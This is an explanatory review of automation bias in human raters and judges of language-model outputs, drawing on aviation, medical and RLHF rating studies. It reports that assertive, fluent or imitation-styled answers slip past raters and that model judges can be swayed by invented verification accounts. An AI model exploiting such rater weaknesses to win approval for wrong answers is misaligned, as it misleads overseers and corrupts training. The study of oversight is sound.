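# Automation bias among human raters and judges of language-model outputs

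## What do raters do, and what would count as automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. Psychologists first described it in people who worked with automated aids, chiefly pilots and later doctors. Other researchers have since applied the term to people who use language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These people include raters, whom developers pay to score, compare or label the models' answers. Developers use the ratings to train the next version of a model and to evaluate the current one. When a rater approves a wrong answer because it reads well, the mistake enters the training data, and the model can learn to produce more answers like it.

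In experiments on AI oversight, people have the slightly different role of judge. A judge decides whether a model's answer is right, often with help such as a written argument from a second model. A model that makes this decision is called a model judge.

### The rating tasks

Lambert (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that the most common way to collect preferences is to show a rater two or more answers to the same question and ask which is better. The rater usually marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have five points, with a tie in the middle, and others have eight and no tie, which forces a choice. Suppose the question is when the Golden Gate Bridge opened. Answer A gives 1933 in a tidy paragraph, and answer B gives 1935 in one line. The bridge opened in 1937, but the rater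 still has to choose and will probably choose A. As Lambert points out, the "chosen" answer in such data need not be correct, only better than the alternatives shown.

To give a correctness verdict, the rater reads one answer, such as a worked algebra problem that ends in x = 7, and marks it right or wrong. Researchers can count the rater's errors directly by comparing each verdict with a gold label, the trusted verdict for that item. In a pairwise task, the closest equivalent is how often the rater prefers a wrong answer to a right one.

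In rubric scoring, raters grade each answer against written criteria. In an example scale from Lambert, a 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, a 4 means correct, clear and useful, and a 2 means partially correct but confusing or incomplete. Each grade combines correctness with presentation, so a rater who gives a 4 to a clear lease summary that misstates the notice period may be rewarding its clarity.

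In the remaining task, the rater reviews a verdict that a model has already given. For example, a model judge has marked a summary as faithful to its source, and the rater either confirms the mark or changes it. The rater can usually confirm it with one click, but has to read the source to change it responsibly.

### From ratings to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such ratings to train a model in three steps. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions. They then collect preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the first model generates answers to a range of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

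The reward model gives every answer a number, r. In the standard version, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. Developers commonly reduce even an eight-point scale to "chosen" and "rejected" before this step.

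The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If raters prefer polished wrong answers to plain right ones 73% of the time, a reward model that predicts those raters well will score the polished wrong answer about one point higher. According to Lambert, raters' preferences for longer answers, certain formatting, particular openings, and agreement with the user's stated beliefs can all pass into the final model in this way.

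Developers no longer train models on human ratings alone. In mathematics and some other fields, a program can often check the answer, and developers train on the result. Models also supply many of the ratings that people once did, and Lambert writes that the exact mix of human and model preferences behind the latest systems is unknown. Human judgment still matters most where no program can settle the question. The case for relying on it there rests on the intuition, which Lambert states, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. That seems safe to assume for a short poem, but less obviously so for a forty-line proof with one false step.

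### Automation bias, and why raters fit it awkwardly

The usual definition of automation bias, from Mosier and colleagues, is the use of "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions). It can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, as when a doctor cancels a sound prescription because the software raises a false alarm. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a doctor signs a dangerous prescription because no alarm appears.

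Complacency is a related problem in which a person monitors an automated system less than its reliability warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on complacency and automation bias, concludes that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. It finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention, which describes a pilot's situation better than that of a rater with a single answer on the screen.

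Over-acceptance means rating wrong outputs as right, for any reason. Automation bias is over-acceptance that happens because the rater relied on the machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence themselves.

In rating work, the automated advice is hard to separate from the thing being judged. A pilot's warning light gives advice about the engine, and the pilot can compare it with other gauges. The pilot's task is to fly the aircraft and doesn't include grading the light. A rater has to grade the model's answer, which is also the handiest source of information on the question it answers. A rater deciding whether a model has described a drug interaction correctly can look the drugs up. If she instead reads the description, finds it plausible and marks it right, she has used the model's statement as evidence for itself. That comes close to Mosier's definition, although no separate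 piece of advice was involved.

With pre-filled verdicts, the machine is advising the rater about something other than itself, as in the older arrangement. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* accordingly names algorithm-assisted annotation as a possible source of automation bias. *Black Box Warning*, an article on infectious-disease consultation, uses the term more loosely, applying it to doctors who take a language model's fabrications at face value. Those doctors are users who want help with a patient, and they have not been asked to assess the quality of the answer.

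Automation bias is also awkward to measure in raters. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* counted omission errors by comparing participants whose software had failed to raise an alert with a control group that had no software, so the extra missed errors were attributable to the aid. Rating studies can't use this control, because without the model's answer there is nothing to rate. Researchers have to vary something else about the task, depending on the suspected cause.

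A rater may defer to the machine, accepting a flawed answer because a model produced it when she would judge the same words more strictly from a stranger. An experiment can test this by keeping the text fixed and changing the stated author. The rater may instead be swayed by fluency, length, a confident tone or an orderly set of steps, whoever wrote the answer. An experiment can test this by keeping the error and the stated author fixed and changing the style. Or the rater may never open the source or run the code, perhaps because the pay does not cover the time it takes. Researchers can test for this by recording what raters open or by varying how much they earn for catching an error.

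One of these causes can lead to another, since confident prose may be why a rater does not check. Another cause is lack of knowledge. Some raters check in good faith but fail because they don't know enough, and neither a warning about machines nor better pay would help them much.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose two raters check the same 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time. The first rater accepts every answer. She agrees with the gold label on the 900 right answers, so she is 90% accurate, but her false positive rate (the share of wrong answers she marks as right) is 100%. The second rater accepts 85% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. He correctly accepts 765 answers and correctly rejects 70, so he is 83.5% accurate. He scores lower on accuracy, the usual measure, even though he is the only one who detects any wrong answers. Of the answers he accepts,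 3.8% are wrong, compared with 10% of hers, but he also rejects 135 right answers.

Which rater scores higher depends on the model as much as on the raters. If the model were right half the time, the rater who accepts everything would score 50% and the other rater 77.5%. The two score the same when the model is right about 82% of the time. Above that point, the rater who accepts everything without reading it scores higher on plain accuracy.

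Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates two quantities that accuracy combines, sensitivity and the response criterion. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses it to describe the monitoring of AI systems in general. In this framework, each answer gives the rater an impression of soundness. Right answers give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The rater accepts answers whose impression is above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, or how different right and wrong answers look to the rater. The response criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold, or how much doubt the rater needs before rejecting an answer.

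Both come from two observed rates, the share of right answers accepted (H) and the share of wrong answers accepted (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. With the signs arranged this way, a negative c means a leaning towards acceptance. The rater who accepts 85% and 30% has a d′ of 1.56 and a c of −0.26. For the rater who accepts literally everything the formula breaks down, since z(100%) is infinite. Someone who accepts 99% of right answers and 99% of wrong ones comes close enough: her d′ is 0, her c is −2.33, and her accuracy is still 89.2%. A d′ of zero means, as *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) puts it for detectors in general, that she cannot tell signal from noise. In a rater it may also mean that she never tried.

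A lenient criterion can be appropriate. The best criterion depends on the harms and benefits of each outcome, according to the same work, and also on how common errors are. If nine answers in ten are right and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a rater should reject an answer only when the evidence favours "wrong" by more than nine to one. The table shows the results when the rater with a d′ of 1.56 adopts that criterion, under the standard assumption of two bell curves of equal width.

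| Rater | Right answers accepted (of 900) | Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 900 | 100 | 90.0% |
| d′ = 1.56, accepts 85% and 30% | 765 | 30 | 83.5% |
| d′ = 1.56, line placed for the highest accuracy | 887 | 73 | 91.4% |

He is no better or worse at spotting errors, but he now accepts nearly three in four wrong answers, and his score has risen by eight points. A developer who paid raters for agreement with gold labels on a good model's answers would be rewarding this behavior. If accepting a wrong answer were nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best line between accepting and rejecting would be in the middle, and the same rater should accept about 78% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones.

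The line can also move while sensitivity stays put. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave five model judges 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met every requirement or broke one of them. The researchers attached increasingly detailed accounts of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work. The model judges went on catching nearly all the planted errors, 99.3% with no account and 100% with the most detailed one. The most susceptible of them, however, went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. The evidence against each wrong recommendation was always in view, and the subjects were models, so the experiment is no guide to how people behave. (Chen and colleagues treat rejection as the positive response. Their "false alarm" is a right answer rejected, and a negative c in their paper means a readiness to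 reject.)

People can also err toward rejecting advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including ones on skin-cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When the AI contradicted a person's first choice and was right, people adopted its advice 34% of the time. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. If adopting the advice counts as acceptance, the formulas above give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, which means that people had little ability to tell good advice from bad and were reluctant to take any. However, these people had already chosen their own answer before the AI contradicted it, which raters usually haven't done.

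*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that two people can reach identical results with different thresholds. The suspected causes of over-acceptance should affect criterion and sensitivity differently. Deferring equally to every answer would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers together, which shifts the criterion but leaves sensitivity unchanged. A rater who stops checking loses the evidence that distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so sensitivity should fall. Good prose acts much like deference when right and wrong answers are equally well written, but if the wrong answers are better written, raters' impressions of the two groups become more alike and sensitivity drops. The false positive rate can rise in all these cases, so the acceptance rate for right answers must also be measured to tell whether criterion or sensitivity has changed.

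## What did studies in aviation and medicine find?

The early experiments on automation bias gave participants an automated aid that was usually right and instruments that were always right. Participants who followed the aid into a mistake had better evidence on the same screen. Raters seldom have such evidence next to the answer they are grading, so the error rates do not carry over directly to rating work. But the experiments show more clearly than rating studies can how an aid affects its user.

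### The flight experiments

Linda Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on research she did with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and others, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on their aircraft's symbol, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed marked points on a map or gauges moved into a red zone. Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events on the screen and showed how to respond. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

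The flights contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, gave no prompt for six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. Of the six events without a prompt, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). (The report's discussion puts accuracy with the aid at 65% on these events, but an average of 2.44 misses implies 59%.) An event counted as missed only if the student pressed no button at all. Both groups faced identical events while doing the same joystick task, so the difference is good evidence that the aid itself made people less watchful.

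Commission errors were more common. The students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six. The study had no comparison group for these errors because students without an aid had no wrong instructions to follow.

Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about six fewer on the other 12. If those rates held, the aid would start doing more harm than good once it was wrong on about one event in five. They might not hold, since people could become warier of an aid that failed more often.

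The students relied on the aid too much even though they underrated it. On average they estimated that it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%, and they underrated its instructions by a similar margin. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match). Those who estimated that it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (−0.44), although they may have counted more mistakes because they were checking.

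Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, had pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. Because people can sincerely report checks they didn't make, researchers who want to know whether they verify a machine's output need to record what they look at instead of relying on their accounts.

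### Mammograms, prescriptions and heart traces

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious an image looks. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

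| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists scored within three points of one another, so those scores were almost useless for predicting who would resist a wrong suggestion. Experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong.

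The drop is measured between images with correct suggestions and images with wrong ones, so it includes the loss of a helpful hint as well as the harm of a misleading one. The researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of those in the main set wrong. The experiment therefore measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, but not the error rate to expect from a product in daily use.

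Other evidence on expertise is mixed. According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on medication safety, reliance falls as people gain experience and confidence in their own decisions, but familiarity with a technology can also make them less cautious and lead them to doubt their instincts. One finding among pilots was that the more experienced ones were more prone to omission errors. Experience in reading mammograms is different from experience with a particular machine, and a senior professional usually has both.

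Unlike the mammogram experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* included a comparison with no software. Relative to that baseline, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of real machine errors in reading heart traces. Clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the false diagnosis led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The clinicians caught most of these errors, which is a better record than the radiologists had with their wrong suggestions.

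### The pooled estimates

*Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), drew on 74 studies from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. Its pooled estimate is that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms. If doctors working alone made the wrong decision in 20% of cases, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%.

The flight experiment looks far worse on this measure, since its omission errors rose nearly fourteenfold. Much of the contrast comes from different error rates without an aid. Students flying without one hardly ever missed an event, so dividing by their low error rate gives a large ratio. Medical decisions are harder, and people get many of them wrong even without an aid.

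Studies also differ in when people see the advice. Goddard and colleagues report one result in which clinicians overrode their own correct decisions in 6% of cases. These clinicians, like the people in Berger and colleagues' data, had judged the case before seeing the advice, so they already had a view to defend. A rate of switching from right to wrong does not cover people who see the machine's answer first and never form their own view.

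Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found large discrepancies in how studies report automation bias, which is another reason not to rely on one pooled number. Few of the studies reported a test of statistical significance against a control condition.

### Attention and workload

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how monitoring changes over time. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while monitoring an automated routine that checked for system malfunctions. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For the others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

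After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people using one whose reliability varied. The constant condition included both steadily good and steadily poor automation, which suggests that predictability, and not only a good record, dulls attention. When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

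Raja Parasuraman later developed an explanation with Dietrich Manzey in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. An operator has limited attention and several tasks. The aircraft drifts at once if he neglects the joystick, but usually nothing happens if he neglects the automated task, so his attention moves to the joystick. Most of the checks he skips would have found nothing, so skipping them seems safe until the automation fails. On this account, practice does not prevent this, because the automation usually works during ordinary practice. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in experts as well as novices.

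The explanation can extend to people who look at the contrary evidence but don't take it in. It fits less well with what Lyell and Coiera found in medicine. Contrary to the prevailing view in aviation research, they found automation bias in people who had only a single task. These tasks typically involved diagnosis and had high verification complexity, meaning that checking the machine's answer took a lot of mental work. To judge whether a drug alert is right, for example, a doctor may have to compare the drug against the patient's other medicines, kidney function and allergies. Lyell and Coiera conclude that cognitive load drives the error, whether the load comes from doing several tasks at once or from one difficult task.

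That would put raters at risk too, since they often have one long answer to check and nothing else to do. However, the evidence that harder tasks produce more automation bias is mixed, and researchers measure complexity in different ways. Some use the mental demands of a task, while others rank tasks by how many people get them right.

A study by Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi (2019) gives more direct evidence that people check less when they have help. It measured checking by how long participants viewed information while prescribing. Participants with decision support viewed less of it than those without. When the support was wrong, participants who checked less made more prescribing errors. The software probably caused the fall in checking, because that result compares experimental conditions. The link between checking less and making errors is an association, and people who check less may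 also be weaker prescribers for other reasons.

### Is monitoring less a mistake?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers inferring complacency from missed faults. If complacency means monitoring a system less than its reliability warrants, demonstrating it requires saying how much monitoring was warranted. Nobody can watch every instrument all the time, so even an operator who divides attention perfectly will miss some faults.

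In Skitka's flight simulation, a gauge stayed in the red zone for 10 seconds and then returned to a safe value. A student who glanced at it every 20 seconds would miss half of the events that the aid did not announce. If she had to spend the rest of the time on the joystick, checking every 20 seconds might have been the best she could do.

Students without the aid missed almost none of these events while working the same joystick, so it was possible to catch them. But these students had to find all 100 events themselves, so they gained a great deal from watching the gauges. For students with the aid, most glances at a gauge would have revealed nothing that the aid did not also announce. The comparison shows that the aid caused the misses, but not that the students who had it were wrong to watch the gauges less.

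Two other results from the same experiment count against the idea that students with the aid had sensibly balanced their attention between the gauges and the tracking task. They did not track the target significantly better than students without the aid, so any attention they took off the gauges did not measurably improve their tracking. Following the wrong instructions is also hard to explain this way, because each instruction named the gauge to respond to, and one glance would have shown that the gauge was normal.

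The experiment with constant and variable automation is open to the same objection. People with variable automation caught more failures, but they might have been monitoring more than was necessary. We can't call either group's behavior a mistake without knowing how harmful a missed malfunction was compared with a lapse in tracking or fuel management.

Alberdi (2009) also criticises the term "over-reliance", arguing that it can misdescribe why people make omission errors with alerting systems and lead organisations to respond with training or new procedures that leave some of the causes in place. Even a careful radiologist, for example, may make more of these errors when she uses a program that marks suspicious mammograms. Suppose that one mammogram in 100 shows a cancer, and that the program marks 90% of the cancers and 20% of the healthy images. An unmarked image then has about a 1 in 800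 chance of showing cancer. A radiologist who knows this has good reason to worry less about a faint shadow on an unmarked image. She will miss more of the cancers that the program missed, however carefully she looks, because she now needs stronger evidence before she calls a patient back. In signal detection terms, her response criterion has moved while her sensitivity has stayed the same, so telling her to look harder would not move the criterion back.

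### Accountability, training and a second person

Mosier and colleagues varied how far pilots had to account for their performance and found no significant effect. In all conditions, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. However, the researchers found this pattern after the fact, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The null result is not strong evidence that accountability has no effect, because an experimenter's demand in a simulator may be too weak to change how professionals work, and stronger forms of accountability could still have an effect.

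The experiments also provide little evidence about what happens when people who accept bad advice suffer the consequences themselves. The students took part for course credit and the pilots flew a simulator, so nobody was in danger. When clinicians accepted a false reading of a heart trace, their patients took the unnecessary drugs.

Skitka tested several remedies in a second flight experiment with 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. In each pair one student flew while the other helped to watch the instruments and did two-digit multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Students received one of three kinds of training:

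- The usual instructions said that they could check the aid against the instruments. These students followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions.
- A stricter version said that they must check it. The average was 3.31, which was not reliably different.
- The third version explained automation bias, described the two kinds of error and how to prevent them, and also required checking. The average was 2.59, reliably lower than in either of the other groups.

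The best training removed about a third of the commission errors, but students who had it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" added to every on-screen instruction made a difference. Nothing the experimenters tried reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in a journal article on crews and solo performers.

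Surprisingly, adding a second student did not help. People often put in less effort in groups than they do alone, and each student may have left some of the watching to the other. The multiplication problems also took up part of the second student's attention. The experiment did not test two people who assess the same output separately, without seeing each other's verdicts, so its result may not apply to them.

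Training helped with only one kind of error, plausibly because a wrong instruction appears at a definite moment and reminds people of what they learned. When the aid fails to announce an event, they get no such reminder and would have to keep scanning the gauges for the whole flight. Raters are in a better position because the wrong answer is in front of them when they have to decide. However, an omission from the answer, such as a missing drug warning, is closer to the unannounced event.

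The drop from 3.84 to 2.59 could reflect a change in sensitivity or only in criterion, because these averages exclude students' responses to the aid's correct instructions.

### Disuse

People can also neglect automation that would have helped them. Human-factors researchers call this disuse, and false alarms commonly cause it. For example, a warning system might detect 99% of cases of a dangerous fault and sound falsely on only 1% of flights without the fault. If only one flight in 10,000 has the fault, about 99 of every 100 alarms will still be false. It is reasonable for a crew to learn from this to disregard the alarm, but they will probably disregard a real one as well.

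Designers can cause this by setting an alarm to catch as many faults as possible without considering how rare faults are. A less sensitive alarm produces fewer false alarms but misses more real faults, and crews who have come to depend on it then make more omission errors.

Trying to make people distrust machines carries a similar risk. The students in Skitka's first experiment could have avoided their extra errors by ignoring the aid, but then they would have done no better than the students who had no aid.

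## How often do raters accept wrong answers, and what about an answer makes them do so?

In one study, programmers checked a model's code for mistakes and passed about 39% of the wrong answers. They could run the code they were judging. In another study, crowdworkers, members of the public who do short paid tasks online, overlooked roughly 80% of the factual errors in a model's answers. They typically spent less than three minutes on two answers.

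### Measured miss rates

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked the free version of ChatGPT (then running on the GPT-3.5 model) 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They checked ChatGPT's answers against the accepted human ones and sources such as official documentation, and found that 52% contained incorrect information.

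In the rating experiment, 12 programmers, 11 of them students, worked through up to eight of the questions. For each question, they rated the correctness of ChatGPT's answer and a human answer, both shown in the same format. ChatGPT's answers to five of the eight questions were wrong. The programmers could search the web and run code, but could not open Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes and finished five questions on average, or about two minutes per answer. They failed to identify the wrong answers 39.34% of the time.

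Kabir and colleagues give the acceptance rate for wrong answers more precisely than their data can support. It comes from 12 people and 56 pairs of ratings, only some of which included a wrong answer. They also counted an answer as wrong if any statement in it was wrong, so accepting a good solution with one misused term counts the same as accepting code that crashes. Without a matching acceptance rate for ChatGPT's right answers, we can't calculate d′ or tell whether the programmers were lenient or couldn't see the errors. The programmers did see some difference, since they rated the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness on average and ChatGPT's answers 3.21.

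Seven of the 12 said they had missed errors because ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and readable explanations convinced them, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. They gave these reasons after the fact, so the reasons may be unreliable, as were the memories of the pilots who "remembered" cues that had never been there. The study found no significant relation between overlooking errors and how familiar people said they were with the topic, but with such a small sample it could easily have missed one.

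The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of the pairs, and 77% of those answers were wrong. ChatGPT was wrong on most of the questions anyway, which makes the 77% less striking, but there is no sign that the programmers favoured it mainly when it was right.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used less technical material. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and crowdworkers marked each answer for seven kinds of error. The researchers told the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. In answers written without style instructions, the crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.3% and the researchers found them in 20.3%. Even if every answer the crowdworkers marked was wrong, they missed about 79% of the wrong ones.

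That estimate is rough too. The researchers' figure rests on about 60 answers, and they acknowledge that their own verdicts are not strictly unbiased. They also combined several crowdworkers' marks on each answer by majority, so an error that only one person noticed would usually not count. The crowdworkers earned 60 pence per pair of answers, at a median of over £13 an hour. That implies they had less than three minutes to read two answers and check each for seven kinds of error, and few people could look up many facts in that time. Each claim in a how-to guide needs its own search, while running code once can reveal some of its mistakes.

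Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked whether readers are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. In their first experiment, 122 people read a model's answers with its usual explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Most participants had no specialist knowledge, and for the trivia questions they were told not to look anything up.

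The researchers measured the readers' performance by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The readers scored 0.589 for GPT-3.5, 0.602 for PaLM 2 and 0.592 for GPT-4o mini. If the impressions of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, then

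d′ = √2 · z(AUC),

which puts these readers between 0.3 and 0.4. The more discerning rater in the earlier worked example had a d′ of 1.56. With a d′ of 0.33, a rater who accepted 80% of right answers would also accept about 70% of wrong ones.

A model assigns a probability to each possible answer as it selects one, and those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. Readers normally see only the text, which conveyed less of this information. The questions were harder than a typical set because the researchers chose them to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got between 50% and 63% right.

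| Study | Material | Who judged, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues | GPT-3.5's programming answers | 12 programmers with web search and code tools | Passed 39% of wrong answers |
| Hosking and colleagues | Summaries, product descriptions and guides | Crowdworkers, under three minutes per pair | Missed about 79% of answers with factual errors |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Multiple-choice and trivia answers | 122 readers using their own knowledge | AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60 |

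The newest model in the table, GPT-4o mini, came out in 2024, and the rates may not hold for later models. Better models make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to spot. Raters also have reason to be more lenient when errors are rare. But people who have used chatbots for years may have learned where to be suspicious.

### Overall ratings

Raters who give an overall verdict, such as which of two answers is better, decide for themselves how much an error matters.

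Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in 900 answers and another group score the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. An unreasonable refusal to answer lowered it by nearly a full point, while factual errors and misstatements of material in the request each lowered it by only about 0.2 to 0.35 points.

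The second group may have noticed factual errors and forgiven them, or they may not have noticed them. The method also tends to understate the effect of factual errors. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and they miss most factual ones, so the regression treated many inaccurate answers as accurate. If the scorers gave those answers lower scores too, the regression would not count the reduction as an effect of factual errors. But whichever explanation is right, a developer who trains on the overall score gets little information about accuracy.

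As an attention check, researchers in the same study sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also found more factual errors in it, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. A poor general impression seems to have made them readier to see errors, and a good one could have the opposite effect. Overall scores also followed particular errors more closely when people had checked the answer for those errors first.

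Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found a large gap between ratings and accuracy. At the time, several groups were training small, freely available models on ChatGPT's outputs and reporting that they nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues trained their own imitation models and had 71 crowdworkers blindly compare the models' outputs with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

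The imitation models did less well on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ChatGPT scored 31. The larger of two base models fell from 20 to 15 after imitation training, and the smaller one fell from 17 to 10. The models had learned ChatGPT's style. In one example, an imitation model explained the difference between two machine-learning algorithms in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

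The study shows that average ratings can rise a long way while factual accuracy falls, but it doesn't measure how often raters missed errors. The crowdworkers judged overall quality, and the factual questions were a separate set, so the number of errors in the outputs they saw is unknown. The imitation models had also become much better at following instructions, which is a good reason to rate them higher.

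### Assertive wording

Hosking and colleagues tested tone by adding an instruction to the models' prompts that asked for either cautious and uncertain answers or authoritative and persuasive ones. The crowdworkers did not see the instruction. The last column below again assumes that every answer they marked as wrong really was wrong, so it gives the lowest miss rate that fits the other two columns.

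| Tone | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in | Lowest implied miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The fall in the crowdworkers' error rate is the more reliable result because it is based on far more answers. The researchers' rates of 24.6% and 12.5% represent only about 14 and six wrong answers.

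Each instruction produced a new answer, so the answers' content varied along with the instruction. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. About a quarter of them were refusals, which the figures exclude. The crowdworkers may have caught more of the errors in cautious answers partly because those errors were easier to find, or because they had more time to check each claim in a short answer.

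In the same study, the researchers also asked for answers in simple words, as if for a child, and for answers in technical language, which they expected to seem more knowledgeable and so more believable. The lowest implied miss rates were 80% for simple answers and 76% for technical ones, so technical vocabulary apparently didn't make the crowdworkers miss more errors. This suggests that they were responding to how sure the answers sounded, and not to impressive writing in general.

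### Stated uncertainty

The second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, with 179 participants, comes closer to changing only the expression of confidence. The model's answer to each question stayed the same, but participants read that the model was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of it. Each level of confidence came with a long explanation, a short one or none, which made nine versions.

Readers were most confident when the model's answer was worded as "sure", less confident when it was worded as "somewhat sure", and least confident when it was worded as "not sure". For each difference, the results were more than 100 times as likely if the wording had an effect as if it had none. This held for all three models and both kinds of question.

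The model wrote a new explanation for each version, and when told to sound unsure, it sometimes invented reasons for doubt. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the correct answer is their velocity. In the unsure version, the model wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction. Readers could have lost confidence because of the bad physics as well as the opening phrase. The versions without an explanation avoided this problem because they contained only the answer and the statement of confidence.

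The readers had reason to rely on the wording, because a person who says "I'm not sure" usually is more likely to be wrong. They had no way to know that the experimenters had assigned the wording without regard to whether the answer was right.

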